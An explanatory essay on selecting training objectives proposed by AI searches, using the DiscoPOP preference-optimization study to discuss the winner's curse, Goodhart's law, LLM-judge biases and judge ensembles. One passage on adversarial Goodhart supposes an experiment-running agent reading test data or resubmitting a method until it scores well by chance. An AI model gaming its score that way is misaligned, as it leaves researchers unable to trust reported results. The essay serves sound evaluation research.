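# How to choose among training objectives designed by AI: alternatives to a single judge's score

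## How an AI system searches for a training objective

A training objective is the loss function or training recipe that determines what training pushes a model towards. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. The objective used in its last training stages determines much of how the finished assistant behaves, including how long its answers are and how readily it flatters. Researchers used to write these objectives by hand. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had a language model write them instead, and the search produced a loss called DiscoPOP. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study of automated researchers, which are AI agents that propose a method, run the training, read the score and try again.

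This kind of search proposes and tests candidate objectives, then keeps whichever scores highest. A candidate can score highest through luck or a quirk of the scorer and still be no better than the objective it replaces.

### Preference pairs and the loss

Such a search is easiest to follow in preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers ranked by a rater. Each record holds a prompt, the preferred answer (w) and the rejected answer (l). An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses these records in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers raters like. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can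 drop the reward model and train on the pairs directly, with a loss no more complicated than a standard classification loss.

Their method, DPO for short, involves two models. The policy is the model in training. The reference model is usually a copy of the policy from before this stage, and it stays fixed. Write P for the probability that the policy gives to an answer and R for the probability that the reference model gives to it. The log-ratio difference, ρ (rho), is then

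ρ = log [P(w) / R(w)] − log [P(l) / R(l)].

ρ measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, relative to the starting model. Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so ρ is zero. If training multiplies the probability of the preferred answer by 1.5 and halves that of the rejected one, ρ becomes log 3, or about 1.10.

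Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, observed that DPO and several rival methods share one form:

minimise the average of f(βρ) over all the pairs.

Here β is a positive constant that controls how closely training keeps the policy to the reference model, and f turns βρ into a penalty. DPO uses the logistic function, f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). With β = 1, the penalty for the pair in the example has fallen from log 2, about 0.69, to about 0.29. If training had moved the policy equally far in the wrong direction, the penalty would be 1.39. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy orders badly. The example pair's weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.25, but it would have risen to 0.75 if training had moved the policy the wrong way.

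Other choices of f give other methods. The hinge function, max(0, 1 − z), is zero once z reaches 1, so the pair then stops affecting training. The squared function, (z − 1)², pulls the policy back if z exceeds 1. The logistic function never reaches zero, so pairs that a model can separate perfectly may drive ρ upwards without limit. Tang and colleagues require f to slope downwards at zero so that training starts in the right direction, and they listed three functions from the classification literature that nobody had yet turned into a preference method. Sakana AI, the company behind the DiscoPOP search, remarked that published methods often differ by only a few lines of code. This makes f well suited to a search by a program that writes code.

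### The two loops

The inner loop is ordinary training, which uses one candidate f to adjust the policy on the preference pairs. The outer loop treats each training run as one experiment, scores the resulting model and gets the next candidate.

Lu and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as the proposer. Its prompt described the problem and included the code for several established losses, with their scores. GPT-4 returned an idea, a name and the code for a new loss. A unit test checked that the code ran and gave output of the right shape. If the test failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. Once the code passed, the inner loop trained a model with the new loss, and the model's benchmark score was added to the prompt for the next round. According to Sakana AI, the search ran for around 100 rounds.

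A small preliminary experiment in the same paper used image classification, with validation accuracy as the score. GPT-4 first proposed a variant of the standard loss with softened labels and tuned it. It then switched to a squared error and finally combined the two ideas, which improved accuracy further. The three best losses also worked in longer training runs and with other network architectures.

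GPT-4's weights do not change during the search, so earlier results influence later proposals only through the growing record of losses and scores in the prompt. A loss that scores well by luck will therefore rank too high, and GPT-4 may also imitate it in later proposals.

### Training signal, selection signal, reported result

A measurement can play three roles in such a project. The training signal is what the inner loop fits, which in DPO means the raters' preferences between paired responses. The selection signal is the measurement used to choose which candidates the search keeps. The reported result is the number that the researchers publish as evidence that the winner is good. The three can differ, but often one metric plays two of the roles, and sometimes all three. For example, Lu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades, to guide their search, and also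 reported the winners' MT-Bench scores alongside results on other tasks.

A reported result is most credible when it comes from a held-out evaluation, a test that played no part in choosing the candidate. If a team tests its five best candidates on a fresh benchmark and publishes the one that scores highest, the benchmark is no longer held out and the winning score is a selection score, because the team used the benchmark to choose the winner.

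Four questions apply to any score used to choose among training objectives. How much would the score change if someone repeated the measurement? How far is it, on average, from how well the model does what people want? Can the AI system searching for objectives raise the score without finding a better objective? What does the score not measure?

### The winner's curse

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes an effect of noise that occurs in machine learning, among other fields. If you pick the model that performs best empirically, its observed performance will on average exceed its real performance. This happens even if each candidate's score is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the proof. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate. That candidate's score is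 right on average, and its true value is at least as high as the winner's. So the winner's score must on average equal or exceed the winner's true value.

The size of the excess is easy to work out in a simple case. Let n candidates all have the same true value v, and let each score equal v plus independent normal noise with standard deviation s. The highest score lies below some level only if all n scores do, so its probability of doing so is the single-score probability raised to the power n. Taking the mean of that distribution gives

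expected best score = v + c(n) · s,

where c(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Its value is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. An approximation that Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give for large samples puts it at 2.50 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Most of the inflation arrives early, then, and a longer search adds to it slowly.

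Suppose a test has 400 questions and every candidate objective produces a model that would answer 70% correctly in the long run. If each model gets its own random draw of questions, the standard error s of its score is about 2.3 percentage points. The best of ten will score about 73.5%, and the best of a hundred nearly 76%. Searching through a hundred trivial rewordings of DPO would therefore appear to improve accuracy by almost six points.

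The expected excess is largest when the candidates are equally good. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives figures for three options, which Ben-Haim reproduces. The expected excess is 0.85s when the options have equal true values. It falls to 0.22s when neighbouring values are one s apart, and the best option then wins 73% of the time. Candidates in a search over losses probably don't have such gaps. Tang and colleagues found that different choices of f performed similarly once they had tuned β for each, which suggests that many candidates are nearly equal.

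Testing all candidates on the same questions helps, because an easy set raises all their scores together and favours none of them. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) examined 448 selection pipelines for language models and classifiers, and found that scoring every candidate on the same items gave markedly less optimistic results than dividing the same number of items among separate tests. The paper also proves an upper limit on the bias when noise is independent, even if it isn't normally distributed. For ten candidates the limit is about 2.1s, so the bias may exceed the 1.54s that is typical of well-behaved noise.

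Selecting on a noisy score still has some value when candidates differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models candidates whose true values have a standard deviation of d and whose scores include noise with a standard deviation of s. In this model, on average, a fraction d² / (d² + s²) of the winner's lead over its rivals is real. Half the lead is real if s equals d, and a tenth is real if s is three times d.

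Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better. Instructions take much less compute to test than training objectives, but both can be selected by keeping a change if it scores better. With 16 test items, which the loop reused in every round, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did no better over whole runs than keeping every rewrite that scored higher. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

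The same inflation occurs on public leaderboards, which pick a winner by sorting scores, without any search. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 points too high. The record on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the tasks secret does not prevent this inflation, because it comes from sampling noise rather than from models having seen the questions.

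Averaging k independent measurements divides s by the square root of k, so halving the inflation takes four times as many measurements. For training objectives, these repetitions take a lot of compute because part of the noise comes from the training run. Two runs with the same loss and different random seeds produce different models. Having a judge (a language model that grades answers) regrade one of those models reduces the judge's noise, but only retraining reduces the variation between runs.

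### Goodhart's law

Now suppose that the judge gives higher grades to longer answers, whatever their content. This bias is the same in every repetition. A score then has three parts: the candidate's true value, the bias and the noise. Averaging over repetitions reduces the noise but not the bias.

Suppose candidate A has a true value of 70 and candidate B has a true value of 68, but B's long answers earn it 4 extra points. If each score has 3 points of noise, B, the worse candidate, wins a single comparison about 68% of the time. Averaging 25 scores for each candidate reduces the noise to 0.6 points, but B then wins 99% of the time because averaging doesn't remove the extra points for length.

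The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in 1975. Its familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) follows Manheim and Garrabrant in distinguishing four mechanisms. One of them, regressional Goodhart, covers plain noise, which the law includes on its broadest reading. The judge that favours long answers is an example of causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how length and quality may go together in ordinary answers because informative answers tend to be both long and good, yet selecting for length makes answers longer without making them better. In extremal Goodhart, selection leads outside the range in which the measure and the goal agreed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this harder to anticipate, since the change in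 behaviour can be sharp. Unusual losses raise this concern because a judge that agrees with people about the answers of ordinary models may grade strangely when a new loss produces answers unlike any of them.

The harm the bias does depends on how it is distributed across candidates. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. When the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the law is weak. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a few candidates have enormous discrepancies, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A longer search then does harm because it finds more of these candidates.

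Retraining a model with the winning objective and new seeds, then scoring it on new questions with the same judge, takes little compute and roughly separates luck from bias. The score will usually drop if the objective won by luck, but will hold if it won by exploiting a bias in the judge. Only a different kind of measurement, such as human ratings or tasks with known answers, can expose that bias.

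In the remaining mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, the system being scored manipulates the score. The 2022 paper on overoptimization set this aside because the models of the time were too weak to do it, and warned that this might change. A proposer that only writes a loss function has few ways to manipulate the score. An agent that runs the experiments may be able to read the test data, or submit the same method many times until it scores well by chance. In either case, the score would no longer measure only the objective.

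A score can be precise, unbiased and safe from tampering and still cover too little. If the test contains only requests for help with writing, two candidate objectives can tie on it even though one of them trains a model to give dangerous medical advice. Repeating the test will not help identify the safer one.

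## One judge's score: the DiscoPOP search of 2024

In the DiscoPOP search, GPT-4 both wrote the candidate losses and graded the trained models. Lu and colleagues published a log from the search and the scores and code of the seven best losses. Readers can use these to work out how well one could distinguish the candidates by a single judge's score.

For each of roughly 100 candidate objectives, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the same starting model, a version of Gemma 7B (an open model with 7 billion parameters) that had already learned to act as an assistant from example conversations. Every run used the same public collection of about 7,000 preference pairs and the same settings, including β = 0.05. One run took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips, so training all the candidates would take about 50 hours on one such machine.

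The grades came from MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding, and every question has a follow-up. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10, and the MT-Bench score is the average of the 160 grades. One extra point on one answer therefore raises the score by about 0.006, which is roughly the difference between DPO (7.888) and the hinge loss (7.881).

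### The DiscoPOP loss

With z = βρ, the loss that Lu and colleagues named DiscoPOP is

f(z) = (1 − w) · log(1 + e^(−z)) + w · e^(−z), where w = σ(z / 0.05).

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. The logarithmic term is DPO's logistic loss, the other term is an exponential loss, and w sets their relative weights. The search used β = 0.05, so z / 0.05 equals ρ, and w is 0.12 at ρ = −2, 0.5 at ρ = 0 and 0.88 at ρ = 2.

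When the model orders a pair badly, DiscoPOP is almost identical to DPO. This avoids the exponential term where it grows very large. At z = −5, the exponential term is 148, while the logistic term is 5. When the model orders a pair well, the exponential term dominates and makes the loss steeper than DPO's. At z = 1, its slope is −0.37, compared with −0.27 for the logistic loss.

The switch between the terms makes the loss non-convex. Near ρ = 0, the logistic term is about 0.69 and the exponential term about 1, so moving weight from the logistic term to the exponential one raises the total, even though each term falls as ρ grows. The loss climbs from 0.786 in a dip at ρ = −2.37 to 0.878 at the top of a hump at ρ = 1.44. Training can get stuck in the dip instead of reaching the lower values beyond the hump.

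Training starts at ρ = 0, where DiscoPOP's loss slopes upwards, violating Tang and colleagues' condition that f must slope downwards at zero. The slope there is about +0.78, compared with −0.5 for DPO, so the first updates push the model towards the rejected answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that the bump might help by adding randomness or acting as a kind of curriculum. They also suspected that it might catch mislabelled pairs. In a later test on film reviews, 1.35% of the training pairs lay between the dip and the hump, and the two reviews in each of these pairs were much closer in sentiment than those in other pairs. This is consistent with the bump catching mislabelled pairs, but it doesn't show that the bump improves the trained model.

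The search never varied β, but the loss turned out to depend on it. In the film-review test, DiscoPOP had trouble converging at β of 0.01 or less and at 2.5 or more. At 0.01 the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews instead of positive ones, possibly because it was caught in the dip. At 2.5 and 5 the loss spiked and the model then produced invalid output. GPT-4's code was partly responsible. In five of the seven published losses, including DiscoPOP, it used ρ in some calculations without first multiplying by β, so changing β changed the shape of the loss as well as its scale. Lu and colleagues corrected the formulas before the film-review test. The search could not have detected the flaw because it had no effect on the score at β = 0.05.

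### How much of the lead was luck

All seven losses in the final list beat DPO on MT-Bench. A loss called DBAQL scored highest, at 7.978. Like DiscoPOP, it blends logistic and exponential terms, but it sets the mix by how much ρ varies across a batch of pairs. It beat DPO by 0.09, or a total of 14.5 points over 160 grades. DiscoPOP came sixth of the seven with 7.916, a total of 4.5 points ahead of DPO over the same number of grades.

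The MT-Bench scores have no error bars, although Lu and colleagues state in the conference version's checklist that their results tables give standard errors, as the tables for two later tests do. But they did grade two DPO models trained with the same loss on the same starting model. Their own scored 7.888, and the official one released by the company Hugging Face scored 7.810.

If these two scores are draws from the same distribution, its estimated mean is 7.849 and its estimated standard deviation is 0.078 / √2, or about 0.055. By the winner's-curse formula, the best of a hundred reruns of DPO would then score about 7.849 + 2.50 × 0.055, or 7.99, through luck alone. The best of the hundred new losses scored 7.978.

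The search could therefore have produced its top score without finding any improvement, though it may have found one. Many of the candidates were clearly worse than DPO, including a variant with softened labels that scored only 6.425, so fewer than a hundred had a realistic chance of the top score. If ten candidates were equal to DPO in quality, the expected best score would fall to 7.93.

The noise estimate is also very rough, because two normal draws that differ by 0.078 are compatible, at the 95% level, with any standard deviation between about 0.025 and 1.8. If the standard deviation were 0.025, the best of a hundred reruns would reach only 7.91, and DBAQL's lead would look real. The official model may also differ from the other one in software or hardware, and then chance would not explain the whole gap.

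The published log provides a second estimate of the noise, because GPT-4 sometimes proposed a loss that barely differed from an earlier one. Its first proposal subtracted a margin of 0.1 from ρ before multiplying by β. This shifts z by 0.005 and changes a pair's initial weight from 0.5 to 0.501, yet the loss scored 7.709, compared with DPO's 7.888. Another proposal weighted the pairs within each small batch slightly unevenly and scored 7.872. If these two models and the two DPO models are treated as four runs of one method, their scores average 7.82, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The expected best score among a hundred such runs is 8.02.

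The largest gap involves PADLL, a version of DPO that halves the weight of badly ordered pairs. It scored 7.941, the best result in the logged run. GPT-4 then added a margin of 0.2, another tiny change, and the score fell to 7.613. Part of that fall is the winner's curse, since PADLL stood out because of its high score.

GPT-4 responded to these swings. After the drop to 7.613, it wrote that the margin may have been too punitive, and changed direction. It also wrongly described the loss that scored 7.709 as better than the hinge loss, which scored 7.881, and a later loss that scored 7.738 as slightly better than DPO. So the record that guided the search contained noise and some errors about which losses had done well.

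Repeat runs would have settled much of this. Training DPO and the seven finalists five times each would have taken 40 runs, or about 20 hours on the same machine, which is less than half the training time of the search. Averaging each objective's five scores would have cut the noise by more than half.

### The same losses on AlpacaEval

Lu and colleagues instead ran the seven losses through other tests. Sakana AI said this was to check for overfitting to MT-Bench, and reported that the results "generally hold up".

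The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of about 800 single-turn instructions. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, compares the model's answer to each instruction with an opponent's. The win rate is the percentage of instructions on which it picks the model's answer. A length-controlled version of the win rate uses a statistical model to estimate and remove the effect of answer length on the verdicts. The opponents were GPT-4 and the starting model, before preference training.

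| Loss | MT-Bench | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | Length-controlled, against GPT-4 (%) | Length-controlled, against the starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 | 11.41 | 54.40 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11 | 13.63 | 60.94 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 | 14.89 | 64.14 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 | 15.55 | 64.41 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 | 12.26 | 57.48 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 | 14.78 | 65.18 |
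| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15 | 10.67 | 56.14 |
| DPO, own run | 7.888 | 11.23 | 12.81 | 63.34 |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 11.99 | 14.73 | 59.88 |

DBAQL, the MT-Bench winner, scored below both DPO models in all three AlpacaEval columns. Four of the seven loss functions had a lower plain win rate against GPT-4 than DPO, although all seven had beaten DPO on MT-Bench. "Generally hold up" is too favorable a description of these results.

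The rankings of the seven losses by MT-Bench and by plain win rate against GPT-4 have a Spearman correlation of about 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Random rankings of seven losses would produce a correlation at least this high about a quarter of the time. The positive correlation depends on PFL, which is last on both lists. Without PFL, the correlation is −0.09. With length-controlled win rates, the correlation across all seven losses is 0.14.

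Some of this disagreement is expected. The seven finalists scored within 0.08 of each other on MT-Bench, and it is hard to order candidates that close together with any noisy test. The tests also differ in content, since AlpacaEval has no follow-up questions. The correlation would probably be higher over the full hundred, because a loss that ruins the model should score badly on both tests. But a search needs a selection signal that can order the top candidates, and MT-Bench was least useful for ordering those.

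Lu and colleagues singled out and named DiscoPOP because it did consistently well on these later tests and had an unusual shape, although it was not among the best on MT-Bench. PADLL did about as well, and Lu and colleagues write that the differences among PADLL, AQFL and DiscoPOP were mostly not significant. Selecting this way was sensible, and probably better than choosing DBAQL. But they chose DiscoPOP partly on its AlpacaEval results, so its win rate there is partly a selection score.

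The paper's headline comparison is DiscoPOP's 13.21% against 11.23% for DPO, a gain of two points when each figure has a standard error of about one. With length control, DiscoPOP has 14.78% and the official DPO model 14.73%. In the comparison with the starting model, DiscoPOP leads the paper's own DPO run by 1.8 points, but that run leads the official DPO model by 3.5. The standard errors in that column are 0.3 to 0.4 points, so two models trained with the same loss differ by almost seven standard errors of the difference. The reported errors evidently leave out the variation between training runs. DiscoPOP is ahead of both DPO models in every AlpacaEval column, though every column compares the same trained model on the same questions with the same judge.

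In a second test, models trained on about 8,000 summary pairs summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 again judged the results. DiscoPOP scored slightly below DPO on three of the four measures. For example, it won 87.6% of comparisons against summaries written by people, while DPO won 88.3%.

Only the film-review test did not use a GPT-4 judge. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone, and a separate sentiment classifier scored the results. At β between 0.025 and 0.1, models trained with DiscoPOP scored higher than those trained with DPO and drifted less from the starting model. This is the most independent evidence for the loss, because the classifier does not share GPT-4's preferences. But the test covers only one narrow skill in a model far smaller than Gemma 7B.

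Lu and colleagues also measured how often the model ordered evaluation pairs correctly during training. This accuracy is closer to the training task than GPT-4's grade is, but DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy of the four losses they plotted (DPO, the hinge loss, PADLL and DiscoPOP). They conclude that this accuracy does not track MT-Bench scores closely. It is hard to say which of the two measures deserves more trust without a third.

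The paper reports no test of safety or honesty for any of the losses. If DBAQL or DiscoPOP had made the model more willing to give dangerous instructions or to flatter the user, the search would not have penalized the loss for it. This gap comes from the benchmark, MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study of it "emphasizes helpfulness but largely neglects safety".

### What the judge rewards besides quality

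Apart from the noise, judges have consistent leanings.

The best-known bias in judge models is a preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and inserted a reworded copy of each list, which added words but no information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, compares each judge's preference for longer answers with that of human annotators. GPT-4o-mini's preference exceeded the annotators' by 11.3 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 9.9, while two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured long answers slightly less than the annotators did. When the annotators called a tie but the judge picked a winner, it chose the longer answer 69% of the time. A judge faces similar ties in a search whose candidates are about equally good.

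MT-Bench does not correct for length, so a loss could have scored higher by making Gemma's answers longer. The AlpacaEval results suggest that something like this happened with all the preference-trained models. Against the starting model, DPO's win rate falls from 78.7% to 63.3% after correcting for length, which removes about half of its lead over an even split. The win rate of DBAQL, the loss with the best MT-Bench score, falls from 72.1% to 54.4%, so on these instructions it was only a little better than no preference training.

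Developers may also have tuned models, on purpose or by accident, to the judge's bias toward longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that proprietary models generally rose in the rankings after the correction for length, since their answers were often shorter. The paper describes this as consistent with open models having exploited the bias.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer it reads first or, in some cases, second. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two similar answers to each question, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and favoured the first answer in 30%. The test was hard, since even people could barely distinguish some pairs. In *PRIMEAPE*, the judges together gave consistent verdicts on overall quality in 70% of comparisons. In both orders, they chose whichever answer came first in 16%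 of comparisons and whichever came second in 5%.

This bias could not affect the search itself, because MT-Bench shows GPT-4 one conversation at a time. AlpacaEval does compare pairs, but its software randomises the order of the two answers, as *RainbowPO* (2024) notes. Verdicts that depend only on the order are then random, so they favour no particular loss. But they pull every win rate towards 50%, which makes real differences harder to see.

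Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to measure. In the 2023 data, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 points higher than human raters did, and Claude gave itself one 25 points higher, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure of the cause. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model that prefers its own text may have written the better text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by testing whether the model that wrote an answer ranks it higher than other judges rank the same answer. Good writing is then not mistaken for self-preference, which can still be detected in a model that writes poorly. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which compiles earlier findings, puts the effect at 10–25%, compared with 10–20% for length bias and 5–15% for position bias.

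Gemma wrote all the MT-Bench answers that GPT-4 graded, so GPT-4 never graded its own. Self-preference bias might still have affected the scores indirectly. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) mentions that judges can favour particular families of models, so a loss that made Gemma write more like GPT-4 could have gained points. Nobody has checked whether any of the hundred losses had this effect.

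*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* also reports that judges reward a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. This may be the most worrying bias for choosing a training objective, because a loss that trained a model to sound sure of itself would score well and make the model less honest.

AlpacaEval and the summary test could not reveal biases that their judges share with GPT-4, the judge in MT-Bench. Averaging scores from several different judges can dilute a bias that only one of them has, but most of the judges in these studies favor long answers.

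### The case for judge scores

Scoring 100 candidates on MT-Bench takes 16,000 grades. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, for their validation study and collected about 3,000 votes. Having people grade the DiscoPOP search would have taken over five times as many judgements, and the search would have had to pause for them after every half-hour of training. GPT-4 needs no recruiting, applies the same instructions every time and gives reasons that a researcher can read.

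GPT-4's verdicts also match human ones well on average. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, while two human raters agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures are 66% and 63%. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. The raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

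The match is even closer for whole leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks models using many thousands of votes from users who compare two anonymous answers. Across 38 models, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* found a rank correlation of 0.98 between its win rates and the Arena ranking, up from 0.94 without the correction for length. Lu and colleagues had good reason to cite an automatic test that matches human rankings this closely.

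These figures, though, come from comparing very different models. The six models in Zheng and colleagues' study ranged from GPT-4 to an early LLaMA not trained as an assistant. As the gap between two models narrowed, GPT-4's agreement with people fell from nearly 100% to about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. People probably agree less with each other on such pairs too. The hundred candidates in the search are similarly hard to tell apart, because they all started from one model and one dataset, and most differed from DPO by a few lines of code. MT-Bench also grades answers one at a time, which Zheng and colleagues warn may miss subtle differences that a direct comparison would pick up.

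A judge's score is therefore useful for rejecting poor losses with little compute, like the one that scored 6.425, and for reducing a hundred candidates to a shortlist. Picking the best of the shortlist takes repeated training runs and a measurement with different weaknesses from the judge's.

Jakob Foerster of the DiscoPOP team and other researchers have since tried to avoid the judge altogether. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) notes that comparing preference optimization methods on language models takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results. Itsets out instead to compare them on simulated movement tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the true reward is known. This gives an exact score with little compute, but it must then be shown that an objective that works for a simulated body also works for a language model.

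## Several judges instead of one

GPT-4's grades in the DiscoPOP search reflected the quality of the answers but also GPT-4's own noise and biases. Having several judges grade every candidate can reduce the effect of that noise and those biases. How much it helps depends on the rule that combines the scores and on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

Some of the most detailed experiments with several judges use reward models instead of prompted judges. A reward model also turns an answer into a number, so the same rules apply. Researchers can train dozens of reward models and then select strongly for answers that the models overrate.

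### Average, worst score and disagreement penalty

Suppose k judges score the same candidate. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining scores:

- **Average:** the sum of the scores divided by k.
- **Worst score:** the lowest of the k scores.
- **Average minus a penalty:** the average − λ · variance, where the variance is the mean squared distance of the scores from their average, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

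The table applies these rules to three invented candidates and five judges, with λ = 0.5. All the judges rate A correctly, one overrates B by 2 points, and one underrates C by 1 point.

| Candidate | True value | Scores | Average | Worst score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 7.0, 7.0, 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 | 7.00 | 7.0 | 7.00 |
| B | 6.8 | 6.8, 6.8, 6.8, 6.8, 8.8 | 7.20 | 6.8 | 6.88 |
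| C | 7.3 | 7.3, 7.3, 7.3, 7.3, 6.3 | 7.10 | 6.3 | 7.02 |

The average selects B, the worst candidate, because a fifth of the one judge's error is enough to raise B above the others. The worst score is unaffected by the inflated grade, but it ranks C, the best candidate, last because of one low grade. The penalty selects C only if λ is between about 0.21 and 0.62. B wins if λ is smaller, and A wins if it is larger.

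The worst score is also noisier than the average. If five judges have independent normal noise with standard deviation s, their average score has a standard deviation of 0.45s and their lowest score has a standard deviation of 0.67s. A search that uses the worst score therefore has less protection against the winner's curse, but more against a single judge that overrates a candidate.

The worst score and the penalty both require the judges to use the same scale. Otherwise the strictest judge always gives the lowest score, and the search depends on that judge alone. Subtracting each judge's average score across all candidates from its scores corrects for strictness. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem in reward models, whose scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, by changing the training to pull the scores towards a common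 zero.

The worst-score rule also has a pass/fail form. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies committees of open models that accept a piece of database code only if every member approves it.

### The limit of averaging

Let each judge's error have variance s², and let the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of the covariances over all k² ordered pairs of judges, divided by k². In k of those pairs a judge is matched with itself, which contributes s². The other k(k − 1) pairs contribute r · s² each. So

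variance of the average = [k · s² + k(k − 1) · r · s²] / k² = s² · (r + (1 − r) / k).

Adding judges shrinks the second term but leaves r · s² untouched. With independent judges the variance would be s² / k, so k correlated judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

independent ones. Five judges with r = 0.5 have an average with variance 0.6s², which makes them worth about 1.7 independent judges. They reduce the standard deviation of the noise by 23%, where five independent judges would reduce it by 55%. However many judges join, the panel is never worth more than 1/r.

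| Error correlation r | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share. If all five judges overrate candidate B by 2 points, B scores 8.8 under every rule, and the disagreement penalty is zero because the judges agree. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, split a panel's squared error into the square of its average difference from human answers and the variation around that difference. Extra judges reduce the average difference only if their biases are in different directions.

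Adding judges also doesn't reduce the effect of chance in a training run, because they all grade the same trained model.

### Experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested the rules by using them to select answers. A model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote up to 12,500 answers to a prompt, and the program kept the one that scored highest with five small reward models. An outer loop that keeps the best of many candidate losses works similarly, but with far fewer candidates. The five small models differed only in their random seeds. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, stood in for the true goal. It labelled the pairs used to train the small models and scored the winning answers. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

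With clean labels, all three rules raised the final true score by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model. With flipped labels the gain was up to about 75%, but under the average, choosing from more answers eventually lowered the true score. The worst score and the penalty showed no such decline. In reinforcement learning against the reward models, these two rules only reduced the decline on their own, but prevented it when combined with a small penalty on drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

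This design favours ensembles. The larger model wrote the labels and also gave the final scores, so any bias it had would have counted as correct. The small models' errors came largely from seeds, flipped labels and limited size, and much of that error differs between models.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On ordinary test pairs, the 25 were almost equally accurate. The models disagreed far more about which of many answers was best. At the largest size, two reward models with different pretraining picked the same best summary out of 16 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two built from the same pretrained model.

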